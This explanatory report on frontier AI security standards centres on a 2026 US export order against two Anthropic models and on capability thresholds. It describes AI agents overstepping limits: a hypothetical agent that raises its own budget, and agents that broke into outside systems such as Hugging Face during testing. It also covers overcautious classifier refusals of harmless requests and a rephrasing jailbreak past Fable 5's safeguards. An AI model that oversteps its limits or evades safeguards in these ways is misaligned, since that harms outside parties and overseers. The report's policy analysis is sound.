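# Risk-based and incident-driven security standards for frontier AI, and rules written after a disputed action

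## What a security standard for frontier AI is

A security standard for frontier AI is a stated level of protection for the most capable general-purpose AI models. It may guard against theft of a model, misuse by its users, or unauthorized acts by the model itself. A government can write such a standard in advance, based on an estimate of what a model could do, or in response to something that has happened. The United States faced this choice in the summer of 2026. In June, the Commerce Department barred the AI company Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that this forced the company to switch the models off altogether. In July, AI systems broke into outside computers during testing.

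"Frontier" is a relative term. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, applies it to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a model can stop being a frontier model without changing. This makes the term awkward to use in law. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed what counts as a frontier model among the open questions even when the White House was close to settling a voluntary review of such models before release. Terminology in US government documents is also changing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a 2026 executive order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The new term does not refer to a more powerful class of system.

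### Theft, misuse and unauthorised acts

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. In a typical theft, an employee copies the file to a portable drive and takes it to a competitor.

According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's company, the RAND report identified 38 distinct ways of attacking model weights and set out five security levels. In *Security*, an undated talk on research organisation FAR.AI's website, the speaker explained that level 1 protects against amateurs, level 3 protects against organised criminals and insiders, and level 5 is for a developer that a state has made its priority target. The speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 or moving into level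 3, but acknowledged that no public statement confirms this. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 proposal, sets out requirements for the top level. The levels are ranked by attacker and don't specify which models need which level, so a rule based on them would have to add that.

Misuse is a different problem, because the wrongdoer is a customer. For example, a subscriber might ask a chatbot to write a program that locks up a hospital's records, and the chatbot writes it. Measures against misuse are called safeguards. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, describes them as technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and many add a safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors the exchange and blocks it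 when the request or the answer looks dangerous.

Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company blocks anyway so that fewer harmful ones slip through. Honest programmers therefore get more refusals. Better engineering can reduce them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a design that needs much less computing power and has a much lower refusal rate than the previous generation.

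A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. A narrow jailbreak works only for a specific task, such as finding flaws in one kind of program. A universal jailbreak opens up a whole class of forbidden behaviour, such as finding flaws, writing attack code and chaining attacks together. Anthropic also describes minor jailbreaks, which get past the classifier but reach only harmless requests blocked as a safety margin. Its draft severity scale considers a jailbreak's breadth, how far the result goes beyond existing tools, how little work it takes to turn the result into an attack, and how easily other people could obtain the technique. Anthropic has a stake in these distinctions because it drew them while defending Fable 5.

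In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and expects that someone will eventually find universal ones. If that is right, a standard against misuse has to specify how much resistance is enough rather than simply forbid jailbreaks.

The remaining danger comes from AI agents. An agent is a model joined to software that lets it take many steps towards a goal, such as running programs, sending messages or making payments. Suppose a manager tells an agent to book a hotel within the travel budget. Every room costs too much, so the agent gets into the expenses system and raises the budget. It does this even though nobody stole the model or asked it for anything harmful.

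*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, explicitly or implicitly. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident originates with the AI system. A near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one.

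The word "uninstructed" separates unauthorised acts from misuse. If a criminal hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it, the agencies treat the act as instructed, because an adversary directed it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reduces the test to whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. Unauthorised acts are harder to separate from theft. The agencies' guidance tells developers to pay particular attention to channels through which agents could copy model weights, and an agent that used one would commit an unauthorised act with the same result as a theft.

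### Triggers and legal forms

How much protection a model needs depends partly on what it can do. Developers and governments measure this with capability evaluations, in which the model attempts dangerous or difficult tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, under controlled conditions. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre at NIST (CAISSI since autumn 2026), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, because refusals would hide the abilities being tested. Safeguards need separate tests. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. A capability evaluation of that model without safeguards therefore applies to both, but testers have to check what users can obtain from each one separately.

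A standard's trigger is the fact that brings a duty into force. One possible trigger is measured capability. Another is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Compute is convenient because developers can estimate it before training starts, but it is only a proxy for capability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. A legislature can also use the developer's size, usually its revenue, which spares small firms the paperwork but does not reflect how dangerous their models are. A duty can also begin with an incident, as when a company must notify the authorities after a break-in.

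Any of these triggers can appear in instruments of very different force.

| Legal form | Who must comply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Nobody; developers may follow it | The *Key Practices* of NIST, NSA and CISA |
| Voluntary agreement | Companies that choose to sign | CAISI's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Statute | Everyone within its terms | The EU's AI Act |
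| Agency rule | Everyone within its terms, under powers that a statute gives the agency | The Commerce Department's chip rule of November 2026 |
| Order to one company | The company that receives it | The June order to Anthropic |

The rows overlap more than they appear to, because a company that expects an order if it declines to sign cannot decline freely. In July, Hess reported doubts about whether the White House's voluntary review would be voluntary in practice.

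The chip rule belongs in two rows. Its main trigger, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains, is a general, published threshold. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that provide companies based in China and certain other countries with more than a set amount of computing power, 12 million units on the government's scale. But the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), may also require a licence by informing a particular party that its goods present an unacceptable risk of reaching such a data centre, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* notes. The rule governs chips and sets no security standard for models, and it removed an earlier export control on model weights. Still, it shows how one text can contain both a published threshold and a power to single out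 one company.

### Risk-based and incident-driven standards

A risk-based standard is written before harm occurs, and its requirements become stricter as the harm a model could do increases. It usually relies on capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which stronger safeguards are required. An incident-driven standard is written in response to a particular event, and that event shapes its content.

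An invented rule about the testing of agents makes the contrast easier to see. Here it is in a risk-based version:

> If a developer's model, tested without safeguards, breaks into at least half of the practice networks in the national test set, the developer shall run that model only on computers not connected to the internet.

And here is a version that legislators might write after an escape:

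> Following the incident of 3 March, in which an agent reached the internet through a server meant for downloading software, every developer that tests agents shall close or monitor such servers within thirty days.

The risk-based text takes effect for a developer when its model reaches a set score, which can happen before any agent has escaped. It relies on a forecast that success on practice networks predicts trouble on real ones, and on a judgment that half is the right threshold. The incident-driven text was written because of one escape. It draws on an investigation, which can establish quite exactly how that agent got out but much less about how the next one will.

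Each version also has a gap. The risk-based rule doesn't cover a model that breaks into 45 per cent of the practice networks, even if its developer has left the same server open. The incident-driven rule covers that developer, but it doesn't cover an agent that gets out by e-mail.

An incident-driven standard also depends on somebody outside the company learning what happened. Slides from a May 2026 workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish two channels for this. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments for collective learning. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority. A legislature that wants to base rules on incidents will probably need formal reporting first, and it has to set that up before it knows what will be reported.

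An incident can be the reason a law is written, which makes the standard incident-driven. It can also trigger a duty under an existing law, such as a duty to report break-ins, and that law may otherwise be risk-based. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, combines several triggers. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, places further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, and requires reports of critical safety incidents. A legislature could go further by setting a capability threshold in the statute and letting an agency add specific precautions after each investigated escape.

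A rule's text does not always show why it was written. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the November chip rule the first policy response to a scandal involving the former chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. The agency's own announcement, BIS (2026), does not mention the scandal and cites advances in cloud computing that had made remote access to American chips easier. Both accounts may be true, since a scandal can speed up a rule that officials already wanted. The rule's trigger is a quantity of computing power, which would look the same if there had been no scandal.

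### Contested actions and the four views

Rules are hardest to write well when people still disagree about the event behind them. A "contested action" here can be either a government order against a model or an act by a model, when the facts or justification are in dispute. The June order is an example of the first kind. Anthropic obeyed it but denied that a narrow jailbreak was reason enough to recall a product. The second kind can arise because the official definition of a control incident covers limits that the operator only implied. A developer may say that its agent broke no rule, while an outside company whose systems the agent entered may find that answer absurd. A later standard may vindicate or embarrass the government in the first case and the developer in the second.

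There are four competing views on how governments should proceed. Two are about where the content of a standard should come from, and two are about whether a government may act before a standard exists, so a person can hold more than one.

- **Capability thresholds in advance.** Governments should decide beforehand which levels of measured ability call for which safeguards, so that the protection is in place before anyone suffers harm.
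- **Learning from incidents.** Standards should grow out of the investigation of real incidents and near misses, because forecasts of how AI systems will fail are too unreliable to legislate from.
- **Acting on the model first.** A government that has credible evidence of danger from a particular model should restrict that model at once and write the general rule later.
- **A public process first.** A government should publish its grounds for action, the evidence it requires and a route of appeal before it restricts anybody's model.

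## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

When the US government acted against Anthropic in June 2026, it had no published standard for deciding when a frontier model was too dangerous to stay on the market. The Commerce Department instead imposed export controls through a letter to that one company, then withdrew them 18 days later. The government and Anthropic still disagree about how serious the danger was, and no court appears to have decided whether the department had the power to impose the controls.

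### From release to restoration

Officials were uneasy about Anthropic's models before Fable 5 came out. In April, under a programme called Project Glasswing, the company had given an earlier model, Mythos, to a small group of American firms to let them fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that as the group grew, the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. According to the Washington Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before the June release.

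On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners and Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, to the public. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way around its safeguards. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

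At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times (2026) reprinted its main sentence, which required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any country or transferring either model to any "foreign person" anywhere. This included foreigners inside the United States, among them Anthropic's own employees. The order had no end date and would stay in force until the government sent another letter (HEAL Security, *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

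Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, even though the order was about foreigners.

The company sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, and talks continued for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for use by the organisations listed in an annex to a second letter, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained restricted. Mythos 5 came back first although it had fewer safeguards, presumably because the government could approve its users one by one, which it could not do for a product open to the public.

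On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July but was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for the rest of its Glasswing partners. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

### The government's account and Anthropic's

Officials and their allies gave several reasons for the order, and these do not quite match. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Lutnick justified the order in the letter by citing a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic complained the same evening that he had given no specific details.

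*US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports a fuller account that David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, posted on X the next day. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had broken through the guardrails between Fable 5 and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the administration then "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks presented this as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is second-hand evidence of what anyone said on the calls.

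Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the export-control agency BIS, answered questions about the order at a House hearing on 14 July. His prepared statement, in *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), covers enforcement staff, tariffs and connected cars but does not mention Anthropic. Under questioning, he denied that the order had come from a phone call and said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that when Representative Pramila Jayapal pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the testing centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns.

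These reasons are compatible. A jailbreak makes it easier for a foreign intelligence service to get dangerous help from a public model, so Amazon's finding could have raised the government's own estimate of the risk. But they suggest different conditions for lifting the order, because a patch would resolve a concern about the jailbreak but only part of a concern about foreign access to such a capable model.

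On 12 June, Anthropic said that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and that the order was a misunderstanding. The company had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, and none had found a universal jailbreak. By 30 June, Anthropic was describing a "constructive resolution" and thanking its partners, but it still maintained that the jailbreak technique had exposed no ability unique to its Mythos models.

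| Question | Government's side | Anthropic's side | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the technique get past a safeguard? | Yes | Yes, but only as far as routine defensive work | Descriptions of Amazon's report |
| Did it give attackers anything new? | Yes; Sacks likened the result to operating a cyberweapon | No; weaker models could do the same | Anthropic's list of models; no government test results |
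| Did Anthropic have a fair chance to respond? | Yes; officials spent hours asking it to act | No; it had 90 minutes and no details | Press accounts from unnamed people on both sides |
| Would foreign intelligence services get the models? | Lutnick found an unacceptable risk | Anthropic already barred access from China | None specific to these models |
| Did the quarrel with the Pentagon play a part? | No, according to Sacks | The order was a misunderstanding | Nothing conclusive |

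It is hard to settle how much warning Anthropic received. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company described a 1 p.m. call that set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat. Amodei argued to officials that the bypass was narrow, and they may have heard this as a refusal. It is also unclear what the government had agreed to beforehand. People close to Anthropic told reporters that the company had notified officials of the release several times without objection, and even that it had their approval.

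Semafor's unnamed sources said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used the jailbreak, but there is no public evidence for this. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that nobody could say what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised it in their talks.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sought the missing material in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo. On 18 June they sent Lutnick twelve questions and requested answers by 26 June. They asked for the technical evaluations and the names of the evaluators, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. No public reply seems to have followed, and neither CAISI's assessment nor Amazon's report appears to have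 been made public since.

The secrecy left the government's motive open to suspicion. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export controls as proof that he had been right to drop the company. In late August Judge Rita Lin struck down the label and found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Her ruling gives critics a reason to doubt the government's good faith towards Anthropic, but it dealt with a different department and a different order, and does not establish why Commerce acted in June.

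### The technical evidence

Anthropic said on 30 June that Fable 5, when prompted by Amazon's researchers, had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had not mentioned this code on 12 June, when it described only a small number of minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

One outsider, Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security, has described the Amazon report in detail after Anthropic asked her to review it. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) summarises her conclusions. She concluded that the researchers got Fable 5 to do work it had refused by rephrasing the request, then manually turned its output into scripts for testing repairs. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so the same help is useful to attackers and defenders. She thought that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix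 this, and that any attempt would make the model less useful for defence.

Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. It reported that many less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that all eight models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. The company did not say how many attempts each model had or how often each one succeeded, which matters because a model that finds a flaw once in fifty attempts is less useful to an attacker than one that finds it every time.

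Even if the comparison is sound, it may not address the government's concern. Anthropic asked whether the technique gave an attacker anything new, while Sacks was concerned that a barrier in front of Mythos had failed. Mythos had considerable hacking abilities behind that barrier, and was the first model to complete both of the practice networks that the AI Security Institute uses to test hacking. Even if this gap in the barrier led to nothing dangerous, it could be a sign of larger ones. On the public evidence, though, Amazon's technique did not reach those abilities. Moussouris and Anthropic agree on that, and the government has published nothing to contradict them.

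Anthropic nevertheless trained a new safety classifier to block the technique, and reported that it does so in over 99 per cent of cases. In the rest, it says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, not how well the classifier would handle a new one. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, roughly as Moussouris had predicted.

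When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic passes the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that the company says can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code. If that is right, the user may get much the same help unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request, and the patch that preceded Fable 5's return probably made little difference to what an attacker could obtain.

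People outside Anthropic appear to have checked only part of this account. Moussouris read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and agreed that the technique was ordinary defensive work. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter that opposed the controls and named several other models that could review code in a similar way. That claim seems to rest on general experience with such tools rather than on a repeat of Amazon's test. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the most important outside checker, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's report of CAISI's view, and it does not confirm the 99 per cent figure. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the comparison with weaker models.

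Kessler pointed to CAISI when a member of Congress asked who had assessed the risk, and Anthropic also cites CAISI in defence of the safeguards. Both could be right, since a model can have very dangerous capabilities and very strong safeguards. Outsiders can't tell whether this is the case without CAISI's results.

### The legal basis

Export controls normally work through public rules called the Export Administration Regulations, whose main statutory basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS publishes a list of goods, software and technology, and a company needs a licence to send a listed item to certain places.

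In an is-informed letter, BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, often before it issued a public rule. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, because it covered every foreigner in the world.

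Lutnick relied on two provisions. One was section 744.22(b) of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave this concern some factual basis. But the law firm found no precedent for using a provision about particular countries to require a licence for every foreign person everywhere.

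The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, is part of the 2018 Act and lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had first gone through the interagency and public-notice process that the same section requires for identifying such a technology. Kessler testified that is-informed letters do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications do. That may be true of the letter procedure, but it does not explain how Commerce could skip the steps for identifying an emerging technology.

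Both provisions also require an export. Anthropic would clearly be exporting the model if it sent a copy of the weights to a data centre in Paris. The rules also cover "deemed exports", in which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose.

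Suppose a French engineer on a work visa opens the model weights in Anthropic's California office. She has the technology itself, so the deemed-export rule probably applies. Suppose instead that a French student in Boston asks Fable 5 to check an essay. She receives an answer from a server, but never the model's weights, source code or design.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating the student's exchange as a release would stretch the rules considerably. In 2016 BIS explained that having potential access to technology is not a release if the access does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access. The bill suggests that many members thought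 BIS lacked this power, although Congress sometimes legislates to confirm a power that an agency already has.

The government has two possible replies. The first is that access might amount to releasing the technology slowly, if rivals can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover that version.

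The other reply, which Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is that an answer explaining how to carry out a cyberattack might itself be controlled technology, since the rules cover information needed to develop or use other controlled items. This argument seems more promising because the user plainly receives the answer, but it fits the order badly. Lutnick controlled the two models as a whole, including their use for essays and recipes, and did not say which controlled items their answers would help anyone develop.

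Lawyers differ in how much they doubt the order. Rozenshtein calls the legal authority for it plausible on its face, but thinks a blanket ban would need proof that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Its legal basis is probably strongest where it covers foreign staff who handle the weights. That is awkward for the government, because the Amazon finding concerned what the public could get by asking questions.

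### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. Legion, which makes litigation software, has employees in Canada and had built its product on Fable 5. It asked the judge to vacate the order and, The Next Web (2026) reported, signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement.

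Legion claims the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also argues that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress protects from certain economic sanctions so that ideas can move across borders. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) adds that Legion relies on its contractual right to use the model.

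Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and no ruling appears to have followed. The government could argue that the withdrawal left nothing for a judge to decide, and Legion could reply that Lutnick kept the power to impose such controls again. The government's reading of export law will remain untested until a court rules on it in this case or a similar one.

### The terms of withdrawal

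Lutnick wrote on 30 June that BIS had evaluated the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models, and that nobody needed a licence for them any longer. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the passage from his post on X. He did not explain there how the risks had changed in 18 days. His letter to the company cited three commitments by Anthropic, which the law firm Spencer Fane lists:

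- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future model releases;
- to inform the government of malicious activity.

The commitment on standards seems to have grown during the talks. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for the Covered Models", meaning Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he did not elaborate. Four days later, the commitment extended to models Anthropic had not yet released.

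Anthropic published its own, longer list of promises on the same day. It promised government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power and staff for joint research. It also promised to work towards a shared voluntary standard for the industry. It is unclear whether breaking these wider promises would breach the terms in Lutnick's letter.

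The answer could matter because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes the clause, which lets Commerce do so if circumstances change or if Anthropic fails to keep its commitments. "Circumstances" could cover almost anything, and the commitments are vague enough that a company acting in good faith could not be sure it was meeting them. For example, it is unclear how proactive Anthropic must be in looking for security risks.

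On the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. The government had requested this limit without issuing a public order. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they ignored the voluntary review in the president's executive order of 2 June. He also presented the restrictions on Anthropic as a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models, according to Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*.

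## The case for standards keyed to capability

The main argument for setting capability thresholds in advance is that some of the harms frontier models could do are permanent. A developer can withdraw a faulty chatbot, but it can't recover every copy of a model's stolen weights, and no one can undo deaths from an engineered disease. Protection that becomes compulsory only after the first such harm comes too late for its victims. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of new rules and better engineering to become safe. Its columnist adds that, for anyone who accepts the worst fears about AI, it is the first technology too dangerous to learn about in that way.

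The argument is much weaker for harms that people can repair. If a chatbot helps a teenager deface a website, the owner can restore the page the same day, and a legislature could reasonably wait to see how often this happens before writing a rule. Most proposals therefore concentrate on catastrophes. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, focuses on single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote a Harvard study of how an AI-enabled terrorist attack might happen, said his group chose the same figures because some frontier AI laws already use them (Harvard Gazette, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, 2026).

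A rule fixed in advance also applies to everyone who meets its conditions. In June the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, although Anthropic claimed that weaker models from other companies could find the same software flaws. Under a published threshold, officials would have had to test those models too. Companies have a commercial reason to want this. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be cautious without falling behind rivals. OpenAI would also gain if a common rule slowed its rivals down, so its support is only weak evidence that such a rule would serve the public.

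Developers can prepare for a rule that is published in advance. Moving weights to a more secure data centre can take months, and a company that knows which test result will require the move can start before it trains the model. Anthropic, by contrast, had a few hours' warning at most. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a change to the bill's coverage thresholds could not take effect until at least 180 days after publication and would apply only to obligations arising after that.

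### How a threshold works

A threshold has no effect without a procedure for applying it. The procedure has six steps: name a hazard, set a threshold, test the model, apply the safeguards that match the result, verify them, and review the threshold. Suppose a regulator is worried about attacks on hospitals, and a company has just trained a model called Heron.

The regulator has to name the hazard precisely enough for someone to test for it. "Cyberattack" is too broad because it covers everything from a stolen password to a national blackout. The regulator chooses a narrower hazard, such as a small criminal gang using a model to shut down several hospitals' computers at once.

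It then turns this story into a score. The regulator wants to prevent patient deaths, but no test can measure those, so it asks what stops gangs from doing this today. Suppose its specialists think gangs can already get into one computer but usually fail to spread from there to the whole network. The regulator then builds ten practice hospital networks and requires strong safeguards for any model that takes over at least five without human help.

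It also sets a warning level at three, because a model can improve between tests. Developers already do something similar voluntarily. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some protections before a model reaches the "critical capability levels" in its safety policy. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached an alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but stayed below the critical level, and that Google deployed precautionary measures anyway.

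The company tests Heron with its safeguards switched off and with the tools a gang would have. Heron takes over six networks. The timing of the test matters as well as the score, because a model tested only just before release might already have spent months on the company's own computers without extra protection. The July break-ins happened during testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public.

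Six is above the threshold, so the company must now apply safeguards that the regulator listed beforehand:

- To prevent misuse, it blocks requests to attack networks and checks the identity of customers who need this ability for defensive work.
- To prevent theft, it keeps the weights where neither a criminal gang nor a dishonest employee could copy them.
- To prevent unauthorised acts, it keeps Heron off the live internet during further training.

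OpenAI now recommends the last of these for all frontier training. It tightened its own containment in response to an incident rather than a forecast, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

An independent verifier then repeats part of the test and attacks the safeguards. If the verifier finds a jailbreak, it could judge the severity on a scale drafted by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale gives a jailbreak 0 to 3 points on each of four criteria, which closely resemble those in Anthropic's draft. The most important criterion is capability gain. A jailbreak that gave a gang nearly everything the unprotected Heron can do would get 3 points, and the regulator would presumably fail the safeguards. One that only helped with an attack the gang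 could already buy online would get 0. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

A year later the regulator reviews the threshold. Hospitals may have repaired the flaws in the practice networks, or gangs may have found a different way in. Investigating a real attack would help the regulator decide whether five was the right number, so regulators that use thresholds can still learn from incidents.

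### What the laws key their duties to

None of the main instruments has a government run this whole procedure.

| Instrument | What brings a developer in | Main duties | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security chapter of the EU's general-purpose AI code | 10^25 training operations, which create a presumption of systemic risk; signing the code is voluntary | Define capability tiers and match safeguards to them; report serious incidents | The EU's AI Office, and in many cases outside evaluators |
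| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | State agencies |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Close to SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | A new state office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Close to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with a compulsory audit | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |
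| FRONTIER Act, July version (not law) | 10^26 operations; further duties that depend on revenue and spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Independent auditors; licensed verifiers for the very largest developers |

The penalties differ widely. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York can seek up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. The European Commission can fine a company that breaches the AI Act, which the code helps companies comply with, up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, 3 per cent is $1.5 billion, while $1 million is ten or eleven minutes of revenue.

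All five instruments use compute, revenue or spending to decide who is covered. Capability matters only after that, and mostly in documents that developers write themselves. The EU code comes closest to tying duties to capability, because its signatories must define measurable capability tiers and say which safeguards each one requires. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has risk tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but OpenAI sets the thresholds between tiers itself.

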